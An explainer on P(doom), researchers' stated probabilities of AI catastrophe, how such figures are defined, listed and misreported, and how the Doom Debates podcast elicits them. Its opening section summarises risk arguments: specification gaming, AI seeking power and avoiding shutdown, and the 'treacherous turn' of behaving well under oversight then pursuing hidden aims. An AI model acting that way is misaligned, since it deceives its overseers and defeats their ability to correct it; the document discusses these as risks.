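# P(doom): how AI researchers state the probability of catastrophe and how debates draw it out

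## What P(doom) means and where the practice began

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or another outcome that the person counts as doom. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) stands for the probability of an event A. AI researchers, company heads and journalists have publicly given figures from practically zero to above 99%. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about what advanced AI will do, but some arises because "doom" has no agreed definition, so people are estimating the probability of different events.

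### The argument that the number condenses

The fear is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It would presumably come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at most intellectual work.

Several distinct problems underlie the expectation that a superintelligence would escape human control, and Grey and Segerie (2025) describe each of them in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Developers train a system against some measure of success rather than writing out its aims line by line, and the system may find ways to score well that satisfy the letter of the instructions but defeat their purpose. Grey and Segerie call this specification gaming and report early examples in existing systems. Alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend, can therefore fail even when no one means harm.

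A system with the wrong aim would still find power useful, since money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, and a system cannot achieve its goal once its owners switch it off. If it understood its situation, it would also have reason to behave well while its developers could correct it, and to act on its own aims only afterwards. Researchers call this the treacherous turn. Good behaviour in testing would therefore be weak evidence of good aims. If the system could also improve its own design, its abilities might quickly outrun human understanding, and if humanity did not survive the first failure, it could not learn from it.

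At a conference in Berkeley in June 2026, the software entrepreneur Liron Shapira defended a shorter version against challengers from the audience (*Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, 2026). He claimed that superintelligence is coming soon, that its makers will fail to align the first superintelligent systems, and that even aligned superintelligence would leave the world in a lethal equilibrium. The last claim does not depend on an AI turning against people. Grey and Segerie also describe such routes to catastrophe, in which people hand over so much work and judgement to AI that they lose control of their own future, even though no single system misbehaves.

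People who give low figures reject different steps of this argument. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists three of the disputed points: whether language models can lead to AGI at all, whether AGI would quickly turn into superintelligence, and whether superintelligence would be hard to align. On the second point, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who takes the danger seriously, acknowledged in 2011 that self-improvement might be very fast or might be impossible, because even ideal algorithms could gain less and less from extra computing power. Other sceptics see no reason why a trained system would want to dominate anyone, or they trust governments and companies to slow down once the danger is plain. A few accept that AI may take over but expect it to keep some humans alive, if only to study them.

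Perhaps the most common hope is that AI will improve gradually, so that mistakes show up in weak systems while engineers can still repair them. This helps only if weak systems fail in the same ways as their stronger successors. A system that hides its aims until it is strong would not show the same failures while weak, so much of the dispute over gradual progress is about whether this behavior, known as the treacherous turn, is realistic.

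### A probability for something that can happen only once

P(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes that AI will destroy humanity. It cannot be a frequency, like the rate of house fires that an insurer calculates from past cases, because there are no past cases to count. People also use subjective probabilities in sport, where each match takes place only once. Someone who gives the visiting team a 20% chance of winning should regard a bet on that team that risks one pound to win four as fair.

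A belief stated as a probability has to obey rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Extinction caused by AI cannot be more likely than extinction from all causes together. The figure should also move when new evidence arrives, by an amount that fits the strength of the evidence. A subjective probability does not need a precise mechanism behind it, however. According to *What is "p(doom)"?*, an introductory explainer, the number a person gives may fluctuate with whatever they happen to be thinking about, even when nothing relevant has changed. A difference between 12% and 15% therefore means very little.

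The same explainer defends using numbers anyway, because words can hide different estimates. Someone who says "I'm optimistic" may mean a P(doom) below 1%, while someone else may mean one below 20%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is the best-known advocate of the case for doom, does not accept that defence. Many people credit him with the term, but *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, reports that he did not coin it and wishes people would stop using it. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would be enough to prevent extinction. As early as 2008 he had advised against presenting non-numerical thinking as numerical probability. One reader of the post answered that numbers bring clarity and let people check several estimates against each other. This is a good defence of stating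 a set of linked probabilities, but not of stating a single number, which gives listeners nothing to check it against.

Participants in these debates often talk in odds instead of percentages. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Odds make it easy to work out how far evidence should shift a belief, by way of a quantity called the Bayes factor:

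Bayes factor = P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if the claim is false)

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 20% chance that a used car has a faulty gearbox. On the test drive she hears a whine, which occurs in 60% of cars with a faulty gearbox and 10% of cars with a working one. The Bayes factor is 60 ÷ 10 = 6, which turns her odds of 1 to 4 into 6 to 4, so she should now put the probability of a fault at 60%.

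The same whine would have moved other buyers by different amounts. A buyer who started at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) should end at about 6%, and one who started at 90% (9 to 1) should end at about 98%. All three buyers have learned the same amount from the noise, so percentage points are a poor measure of how much an argument has persuaded someone, especially near 0% and 100%, where many people's P(doom) lies.

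### What a complete figure has to state

King argues that P(doom) can stand for a dozen or more probabilities, and that people who do not say which one they mean talk past each other. A speaker has to specify four things to make a figure usable.

The meaning of P(doom) depends partly on which outcome counts as doom. The narrowest reading is human extinction. An existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. Mass death is not necessarily existential. Grey and Segerie class a disaster that strikes around a tenth of the world's population as catastrophic and reserve "existential" for losses from which humanity can never fully recover.

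These distinctions can greatly change someone's answer. A reader of King's post imagined two people who both think disempowerment very likely and extinction unlikely. One takes "doom" to mean disempowerment and gives a P(doom) of 90%, while the other takes it to mean extinction and says 5%. They conclude that they disagree about AI, though they only define the word differently. Some people expect AI to kill almost everyone but still put their P(doom) near zero, because they think it would preserve a few thousand humans for research. If AI left humanity the solar system and took the rest of the universe, a strict reader of the definition would call that an existential catastrophe because humanity would lose nearly all of its possible future, but many others would call it a good result.

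An estimate of P(doom) also depends on the period it covers. King's examples range from the next 5–10 years to the next 80–200 years, and he notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means any time. A short period excludes slow disempowerment almost by definition, while an unlimited one includes every hazard of the distant future.

A conditional probability is the probability of an event assuming that something else happens. Many people who give a P(doom) figure assume, without saying so, that someone builds superintelligence. Suppose one person thinks there is a 10% chance of superintelligence this century and a 90% chance that it would kill everyone if built, while another person reverses the two figures. If superintelligence is the only route to doom they consider, both have an unconditional P(doom) of 9%, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. They reach the same figure despite disagreeing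 sharply about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be.

Assumptions about what people will do can also make these figures misleading. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends distinguishing the risk of building superintelligence soon, with present techniques, from the overall risk. One commenter objected that developers will use whatever techniques exist when they build it, so listeners who mistake the first figure for a forecast may greatly overestimate the danger. Other listeners underestimate it. Some people give a low figure because they think the danger is so obvious that humanity is bound to take precautions, and their listeners conclude that precautions are unnecessary. The explainer reports a criticism from the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thinks that people in the AI industry treat the probability of doom as fixed, regardless of what they themselves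 do.

Finally, estimates differ in whether they take other people's opinions into account. An inside view is the probability a person reaches from the arguments alone. An all-things-considered estimate also weighs other people's opinions and general track records. The two can differ widely for the same person. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put his own impression above 50% and his all-things-considered figure at 10–20%. Averaging published figures without knowing which kind they are counts some opinions twice, because the all-things-considered figures already include them.

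A statement of P(doom) can be short and still nearly complete. One participant in a LessWrong discussion put the probability that any human will be alive in 100 years at 7%, and at 98% if all AI research stopped immediately. The statement specifies the outcome, the period and the condition, and leaves out only the kind of estimate. The difference between the two numbers shows how much of the danger the participant attributes to AI.

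### From questionnaire to catchphrase

People asked for such estimates before the term P(doom) existed, and on the whole they asked more carefully. In July 2008 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, held a conference on global catastrophic risks. Participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100, which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. The median estimate was 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI and 19% for extinction from any cause. Weapons made by molecular nanotechnology were the only other listed danger with a median of 5%.

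For nuclear war, the median estimate was 10% for at least a billion deaths and 1% for extinction. For superintelligent AI, both medians were 5%. The typical respondent seems to have thought that an AI disaster that killed at least a billion people would kill everyone, although this is a loose reading because the medians come from separate questions.

Sandberg and Bostrom wanted readers to take the results with a grain of salt. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and omitting zeros would tend to raise the medians. The survey also did not specifically sample AI specialists. The Oxford Martin School's *Conference* (2008), a notice of the event, describes scholars from many disciplines and a programme that included asteroids, pandemics and nuclear terrorism. The respondents had also chosen to attend a meeting on catastrophes. Even so, the questionnaire specified both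 an outcome and a date, which most later uses of P(doom) do not.

The term probably first appeared in May 2009, in a LessWrong comment by the programmer Tim Tyler, a sceptic. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), using "doom" to mean the end of the world from any cause. He suspected that those who proclaim great dangers often want to play the hero or attract attention. Another commenter replied that the world's survival is no evidence, since people can discuss the matter only in a world that has survived. This is a reasonable defence of predictions of extinction, which would leave nobody to record that they came true, but a much weaker defence of failed forecasts of collapse that people would have lived through.

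Legg's remark about diminishing returns comes from a 2011 interview. According to LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*, Alexander Kruel ran the project, sending experts a standard list of questions to gauge what academics thought of the danger. Using the notation of conditional probability, Kruel asked how likely human extinction was as a result of badly done AI. Legg replied that it depended on the definitions, and that extinction within about a year of human-level AI was a very different matter from extinction within a million years. For the former he offered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", adding that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Repeating his answer as "5 to 50%" leaves out the outcome, the period, the condition and his warning.

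For the next ten years only a small group used the term. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in late 2021 in published conversations with MIRI, and by one recollection people around San Francisco were asking each other for their P(doom) before Yudkowsky published a bleak essay in April 2022. The term reached the wider public after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023. That spring Hinton left Google, he and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of the field, began to warn of the dangers of AI, and reporters started to ask for P(doom) estimates. By December the *New York Times* was explaining the term to business readers.

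Since 2024 Shapira has run Doom Debates, a podcast and YouTube programme that has become the main venue for the question. He asks his guests for their P(doom) and then argues with them about it. He is open about his own side. In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, he says the programme's mission is to lower P(doom), and he hopes the public will stop dismissing the risk of extinction as meaningless or below 1%.

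## What researchers have said, and which event each figure covers

Few published figures include all four details that make a P(doom) usable: the outcome, the period, the conditions, and whether the speaker has allowed for other people's opinions. The table below gives fifteen figures from twelve people, nearly all of them AI researchers, with whichever of these details are on record. It runs from newest to oldest because ranking the figures by size would suggest that everyone estimated the same event. "Old" marks statements from before 2025, when AI systems were much weaker.

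| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period | Condition | Date and setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | Not stated | Developers build AI as fast as they can | November 2026, public lecture |
| Paul Christiano | "maybe 20 percent" | Listener dead, enslaved or hit by collateral damage | One year | Not stated | November 2026, same lecture |
| Scott Aaronson | 5–50% | Humans doom themselves, with AI as a cause | Not stated | Depends on the definition of doom | October 2026, video interview |
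| Alex Turner | 1 in 3 | AI kills humanity | Ten years | Not stated | October 2026, conference |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies | Mostly decided within about ten years | Superintelligence is created | Autumn 2026, press and X |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10%, "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Not stated | September 2026, BBC television |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Not stated | September 2026, post on X |
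| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated | September 2025, press interview |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70–80% (disputed) | Not clear | Not clear | Not clear | April 2025, podcast |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20%; own impression above 50% | "The existential threat" | Not stated | Not stated | June 2024 (old), public Q&A |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | Not stated | Not stated | April 2024 (old), press report |
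| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.999999% | End of humanity, enslavement or similar | Not stated | Not stated | March 2024 (old), post on X |
| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% | "It turns out catastrophic" | Not stated | Not stated | July 2023 (old), press interview |
| Paul Christiano | 22%; 20%; 46% | AI takeover; death of most humans; irreversibly damaged future | Mostly within ten years of powerful AI | Realistic efforts at prevention | April 2023 (old), blog post |
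| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Everyone dies | Not stated | Superhuman AI built with present methods | Undated in public lists |

### Extinction within ten years

The figures from autumn 2026 are the easiest to compare because four researchers were talking about nearly the same event. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger personally put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he considered the risk from existing models low but worried about rapid advances and AI that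 improves itself.

That week Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Accepting a figure as reasonable is weaker than proposing it, and does not show that he had revised his 2024 estimate of 10–20%, which already allowed for other people's views. Andrew Doyle says that older range covers thirty years, and a person could consistently estimate 10% for one decade and 20% for three.

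In October, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, according to RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), a tabloid report of a conference talk. He and Hubinger may not disagree, since Hubinger's "above 10%" is only a lower limit.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of superintelligence, mainly through what people do in the next few to ten years. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, relaying his remarks from the British press, reports that years earlier he had settled on "10–90%" and felt unable to be more exact. He later decided that the honest course was to take the middle. His 50% is therefore no more informative than the range, and a reader who sees only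 "50%" will probably think he knows more than he claims to.

Irving's figure also assumes that someone creates superintelligence. Reed reports from an interview that Irving expects this in two to three years, so the assumption makes little difference to him, but it could matter a lot to a listener who thinks superintelligence is unlikely.

Within days, press coverage had shortened Hubinger's ten-year period. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* refers to extinction "this decade", although the article gives the period correctly. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) changes the figure to a more than 10% chance that all humans die before the next football World Cup, and attributes it to a "whistleblower". Both versions seem to combine Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. If a 10% risk were spread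 evenly over ten years, about 4 of the 10 percentage points would fall before the middle of 2030. Hubinger's low estimate for present models suggests that he would put the risk in that period even lower.

### Near certainty and near zero

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has given at least two figures. In March 2024 he wrote 99.999999%, and about three months later he gave 99.9% for the next hundred years. The first figure leaves a one in 100 million chance of escape, and the second leaves one in 1,000. No discovery made that spring could justify changing the odds by a factor of about 100,000, so the extra digits are better read as emphasis. TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* describes the outcome loosely, as the end of humanity, its enslavement or something similarly unthinkable.

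Yudkowsky's usual claim is conditional. Public lists give him a figure above 95%, with no date, but the book he published with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" means superhuman AI built with present methods. Soares similarly gives extinction a probability of at least 95% if humanity stays on its present course, according to Zerkalo.az's *ИИ уничтожит человечество с вероятностью 95%*, which cites *The Times*. A person could accept that figure and still be fairly hopeful. If she thought it 90% likely that governments would change course in time, and saw no danger once they had, her overall probability of extinction would be 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%.

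At the other end, lists give LeCun's figure as below 0.01%, with the comparison that AI is less likely to wipe out humanity than an asteroid is. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes a different comparison from him, "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and reports his view that any guess is a wild one. The nuclear comparison allows a much higher probability. Participants in the 2008 Oxford survey gave a median estimate of 10% for a nuclear war that kills at least a billion people this century. Someone who agreed with that estimate could call 1% "a lot less likely", and 1% is a hundred times the figure in the lists.

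A very low figure needs as much explanation as a very high one. One commenter understood the AI researcher Joshua Achiam to put the chance that misaligned AGI kills all humans by 2032 at about one in a million, and asked him why. He might have expected no AGI by then, or no AI much smarter than people. He might also have thought that misalignment would never lead to a takeover, or that a takeover would leave survivors. Someone who only doubts that AGI will arrive by 2032 could still be very worried about 2040, while someone who thinks misalignment would never lead to a takeover need not worry about any year.

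### Bad outcomes without a definition

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a reporter in 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). The phrase could cover extinction, a permanent dictatorship or a terrible war from which humanity recovers. Extinction may account for only a small part of his 25%, so Amodei could easily be less pessimistic than Hinton, who puts the chance of extinction at 10–20%. Articles often place the two figures side by side as though Amodei were slightly more pessimistic. In September 2026 Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within a year, but this was a claim about ability, and he gave no probability of disaster.

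Bengio's 20% has a similar gap. In 2023 he said he had asked people to convince him not to worry and nobody had. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, quotes him as giving "around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", a number he reached by combining several separate estimates. More recently he has described the world's course as playing Russian roulette with humanity. One bullet in six chambers would imply about 17%, but this is a figure of speech, and his published percentage is more than three years old.

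Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas, gave 5–50% in October 2026 and said that it depended on the definition of doom. He counted every kind of scenario in which humans doom themselves and AI is one of the causes. Part of his range comes from including different events, so a stricter definition would narrow it. It would not narrow Irving's old range, which reflected uncertainty about the probability of a single event.

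### Christiano's breakdown

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training language models on human feedback, and he founded the Alignment Research Center. In April 2023 he told the Bankless podcast that there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, as Futurism's *AI Caramba* reported. Headlines soon gave him 50%. His post "My views on 'doom'", which appeared that same month, explains how both could be right. He wrote it because people kept asking him for the probability of "a really bad outcome", and the question has many versions with different answers. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, reproduces the figures beside diagrams that show how they overlap:

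AI takeover: 15% + 7% = 22%

Death of most humans: 11% + 9% = 20%

Irreversibly damaged future: 22% + 9% + 15% = 46%

In the top line, Christiano gives 15% to a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% to a case where those systems do not take over but build smarter successors that do. The middle line covers the ten years after AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gives 11% to most humans dying because of a takeover and 9% to most humans dying for other reasons, such as more destructive wars or terrorism.

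The three totals can't be added together because the events overlap. For example, the 22% for a takeover already includes the 11% for deaths in a takeover. Christiano gets his overall figure of 46% by adding the 22% for a takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for a future that people ruin in some other way. His examples of the last are a permanent dystopia, unwise commitments, and humanity driving itself crazy.

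If someone asks Christiano for his P(doom), he can answer 15%, 20%, 22% or 46% without contradicting himself. His 11% for a takeover that kills most people is half of his 22% for any takeover, so he thinks a takeover is about as likely to leave most people alive as to kill them. The ratio is approximate because the 11% counts only deaths within ten years and the 22% has no time limit, though he expects nearly all of the takeover risk to fall within those ten years. By "most humans" he meant more than half, so none of the totals is strictly a probability of extinction.

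His figures account for people's efforts to prevent disaster. In the comments under the post, he put the chance of a takeover by human-built AI at 50% if nobody tried to avoid it, compared with 15% as things stood. He thought an eventual takeover was 80–90% likely if nobody ever tried. He was uneasy about these conditional figures because he doubted that "no effort" described a coherent world. Even so, the gap between 15% and 50% is larger than the gap between the estimates of many people who argue about AI.

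Christiano asked readers not to rely on his numbers and to treat them as having half a significant figure. He wrote that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% another, usually without new evidence. A reader of Young's post raised a different problem: a future can be neither good nor irreversibly bad. For example, a dictator whom AI keeps alive and in power for a thousand years might still eventually lose power. The remaining 54% is therefore not the probability that things go well.

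Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has a P(doom) about a quarter of Christiano's, but he expects doom to be deadlier. He told Shapira in 2025 that his P(doom) was about 12% and that he put extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. His figures imply at least a 75% chance (9 ÷ 12) that humanity is extinct by 2050 if AI does cause doom. Christiano's imply about a 43% chance (20 ÷ 46) that most humans die, which is a less severe outcome than extinction.

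By 2026 Christiano was more alarmed. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In a lecture in Toronto that November, he said the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if developers took the fastest and easiest route. He also saw perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop his listeners from living normally, because they were dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage.

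Both numbers resemble ones he gave in 2023, but only the coin flip has a similar meaning. It resembles his earlier 50% for a takeover that nobody tries to prevent, so that conditional estimate may hardly have changed. The biggest change was in how soon he expected the danger. The earlier 20% was for most humans dying in the decade after powerful AI arrived, whenever that might be, while the new 20% covers the next twelve months and includes outcomes short of death.

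Press reports of the lecture mixed the statements together. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes both correctly but opens by giving even odds that the world can avert a takeover in "the next year or so". This combines the probability from one statement with the deadline from the other and omits the condition. Other coverage led with a remark that contains no probability. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes Christiano as saying that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That could be true even if the probability were low, because an AI accident would only have to be more likely than each other cause, such as heart disease or cancer, taken singly.

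### What the public lists lose

Most readers see these figures in lists. The best known is a Wikipedia table of about forty names, with one column for the percentage and one for the date. Christiano is listed at 50%, and only in a footnote can readers learn that this stands for his 46% and that he had lower figures for takeover and mass death. The footnotes are often good, and include Hubinger's ten years and Irving's condition, for example, but people who copy the table tend to omit them.

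Some of the errors are in the table itself. It dates Legg's "5–50%" to May 2025, which is when an editor looked up the page. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave that answer in May 2011, before large language models existed, but a reader would naturally take it for a recent estimate.

The table lists Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, at 10–90%, based on a remark he made about other people's estimates. In August 2022, while discussing a scenario in which transformative AI arrives very soon, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of a takeover in that scenario below 10% or above 90%. He was describing which views he found overconfident, and his own estimate could have been 15% or 85%. Irving has the same entry, but he gave the range as his own estimate.

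PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, publishes a *List of p(doom) values*. The list includes a warning that definitions differ and that speakers often leave out the period, but it still ranks everyone together. It also ranks other dangers for comparison. Some of these, such as a shark attack or a year of weekly BASE jumping, are risks over one year, while many of the AI figures have no time limit. Surveys of hundreds of people appear as single entries beside individuals. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, gives 40%. According to the list, the remaining 60% consists largely of "we can pause", so his figure depends on how well he expects his own campaign to do.

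Sorting estimates by the reasons behind them instead of by size would help. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts people by whether they think outside controls on AI can work, keeps ranges as ranges, and marks those who build or fund AI systems. Two people who both say 20% can then appear in different groups if one thinks the problem can be solved with effort and the other thinks superintelligence is a long way off. Readers still can't tell from such a chart what period or outcome an estimate covers if the speaker never said.

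Lists also contradict each other. Wikipedia lists 70–80% for Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum gives around 20% for both him and his co-author, the blogger Scott Alexander. The post's author had run a search tool over transcripts of 392 podcast episodes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed the two men together in April 2025, and Wikipedia cites the video of that interview.

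The higher figure for Kokotajlo is probably right. The forum post calls 20% the lowest estimate on the team, but the only remark it quotes in support is Alexander's, that he is not entirely convinced "we won't get alignment by default". It is easy to attribute one guest's number to another when searching a conversation between several people. PauseAI's list also places Kokotajlo between Dan Hendrycks, whose published figure is above 80%, and Zvi Mowshowitz, at 70%, with Alexander ten places lower. This is not proof, because lists may copy from one another. In the interview, Kokotajlo was pessimistic about how companies would use a lead, which fits a high number, but he also stressed that the team was very uncertain about what goals AI systems would develop.

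### "Non-zero" and other refusals

Some people answer without giving a number. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called the probability "big enough to take seriously" in October 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2024 that it was worth researching very carefully. Wikipedia's table records both answers as ">0%", which is accurate but nearly useless, because the label also fits Yampolskiy's figure and the probability that the software engineer Grady Booch offered in 2023. Booch compared AI doom to all the oxygen in his room moving into one corner by chance.

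The original words were more informative than the symbol that replaced them. Altman and Hassabis both meant that the risk deserves attention, and Booch meant that it does not. There are respectable reasons not to give a number. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". There are also self-interested reasons. The head of an AI company who named 30% would have to explain why he was still building AI, and one who named 0.1% would annoy many of his own researchers.

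Refusals also affect who appears in the lists. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum post objected that people who appear on AI safety podcasts, or who use the term P(doom), are more likely than others to hold high estimates. The author agreed that the collection was skewed in that direction. Sceptics such as LeCun and the computer scientist Andrew Ng rarely appear on those podcasts, and when they do, they usually dispute the question's premise instead of giving a low number.

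## How the question is asked in recorded and live debates

Many people who give a P(doom) in public had never worked one out until someone asked. On Doom Debates, Liron Shapira asks "What's your P(Doom)?", robots sing the question as a theme song, and the guest gives a first figure. The two then debate the points on which they might disagree, and Shapira may ask for a new figure at the end. He made the question the show's slogan, though he acknowledged in a February 2026 talk to video makers, *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*, that some people think it trivializes the subject and that others use it to mock those who worry.

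### One episode from start to finish

In the 2025 episode *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Shapira talks to Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University. Shapira asks for his P(doom) within the first minute or so, and Robins says around 3%. Shapira then takes him through the Doom Train, his list of eleven claims that might each be a reason to reject the argument for doom, and Robins says how likely he finds each one.

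The first three claims together take less than a minute, because Robins's figures are close to Shapira's. The fourth, that intelligence brings moral goodness, takes almost ten minutes. Robins gives it 30% and Shapira 2%. Shapira argues that some psychopaths are highly intelligent, and that people evolved morality because cooperation benefited them, whereas a powerful AI would not face that pressure. Robins says he could be persuaded to lower his figure to 20% or even 15%, but would first want to hear from someone who firmly believes the claim.

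Shapira mostly questions answers that are more hopeful than his own. When Robins gives only a 1% chance that a hostile superintelligence would spare humanity, Shapira agrees and moves on. An optimistic host with the same list might have questioned the 1% for ten minutes and accepted the 30%, and Robins might then have ended with a lower figure.

After half an hour, Robins's answers multiply out to 38%. He says he reduces this to 3%, largely because of what other people believe, and they argue about those reasons for another half hour. By the end he has weakened his adjustments and reached 8%, though he says his gut feeling is still about 5%. The episode's summary reports only the 8%.

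Guests do not always give their first figure before hearing the argument. In Doom Debates' chapter list for its episode with Michael Levitt, a Nobel prizewinner at Stanford, "The AI Doom Argument" starts at 23 minutes and the P(doom) question at 34. Levitt had therefore just heard the case for doom when he gave his first figure, so comparing it with anything he said later would miss any effect those eleven minutes had.

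### What guests think they are estimating

Shapira asked Robins for a number without saying what counted as doom or by when, and Robins did not ask him to specify. Robins later talked about extinction in the next 10 years, extinction in the next 20, and forecasts for 2100. His answer of 3% could apply to any of these periods.

In the 2026 episode *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, Shapira tells Steven Bonnell, a political streamer known as Destiny, that doom is "a variable definition" and roughly means permanently extinguishing humanity's future. When Destiny asks what period to consider and whether only AI counts, Shapira lets him decide. Destiny chooses the next hundred years and includes every cause. He puts the chance that no humans remain at less than 1%, and the chance of a disaster that leaves under a tenth of humanity alive at less than 5%.

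At the end Shapira asks for the probability of "AI doom in the next twenty years", and Destiny raises his figure from 1% to 5%. The 1% was for extinction by any cause within a hundred years, and nobody says whether "doom" still means extinction. If it does, Destiny's view has changed by much more than the rise from 1% to 5%, because the new question covers only part of what the old one did. If he was thinking of a disaster with some survivors, his view may have changed much less.

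Destiny's other answers suggest that his opening figure was too low. About ten minutes before the final question, he gave a 15–25% chance that a serious AI incident would shock people within five to ten years, and a 90% chance that humans would then keep AI under control and survive. Multiplying the chance of an incident by the remaining 10% gives 1.5–2.5% for that route alone, which is more than he had given for extinction from all causes in a century.

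In *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Shapira that P(doom) is not well defined because there could be many different dooms. Vardi would rather ask whether humanity will still be here in a thousand years, and he thinks it will not unless people learn to live within the planet's limits. Shapira then asked more precisely how likely it is that by 2050 everyone, or nearly everyone, will have died and left no descendants.

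Shapira did not define doom before asking for a number in any of these three episodes. He gave Destiny a rough definition on request, gave Vardi a precise one after an objection, and gave Robins none. Three episodes are too few to show how often this happens across the show, but they suggest that guests get a definition only if they insist on one.

Even a guest who specifies the outcome may not regard it as doom. According to Shapira in the show's podcast listing, *Doom Debates!*, an AI enthusiast known as Lumpenspace gives humanity a 30% chance of being superseded by superintelligence and is fine with that. Listing 30% as his P(doom) would make him look worried.

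### Shapira's 50% and the "sane zone"

Shapira tells guests that his own P(doom) is about 50%. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a mid-2026 interview with the podcaster Peter Clarke, he says he means a 50% chance that by 2050 humanity will have permanently lost more than 99% of the value its future could have held. He then offers what he calls a cleaner definition, that the future will contain less value than the present.

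These definitions differ greatly. Shapira says that a simple extrapolation of economic growth would give the future a quadrillion times as much value as the present. If humanity lost 99% of that, it would still have ten trillion times as much as it has today. Such a future would be close to doom under the first definition and a spectacular success under the second.

An outcome that meets either definition could also leave many people alive. Shapira had asked Vardi only about the death of nearly everyone, but he still compared his own 50% with Vardi's figure to show how far apart they were. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference in definitions.

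Shapira's 50%, like Geoffrey Irving's, is the middle of a very wide range. He told Clarke that he says 50% partly to show how overconfident he finds people who say 0.01%, and that he doesn't object to 48% or 52%. In his talk to the video makers, he said that anything from 10% to 90% would do.

He was more informative when he talked about timing. He put the chance that AI is out of control by the early 2030s, with everyone dead or nearly all future value lost, at perhaps 40%. If his total by 2050 is 50%, the risk for someone who gets past the early 2030s safely is:

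(0.50 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.17

Taken at face value, Shapira's statements imply that he expects most of the danger within a few years and would be much less worried in 2035 if nothing had gone wrong by then. A listener who hears only "50% by 2050" would not guess this.

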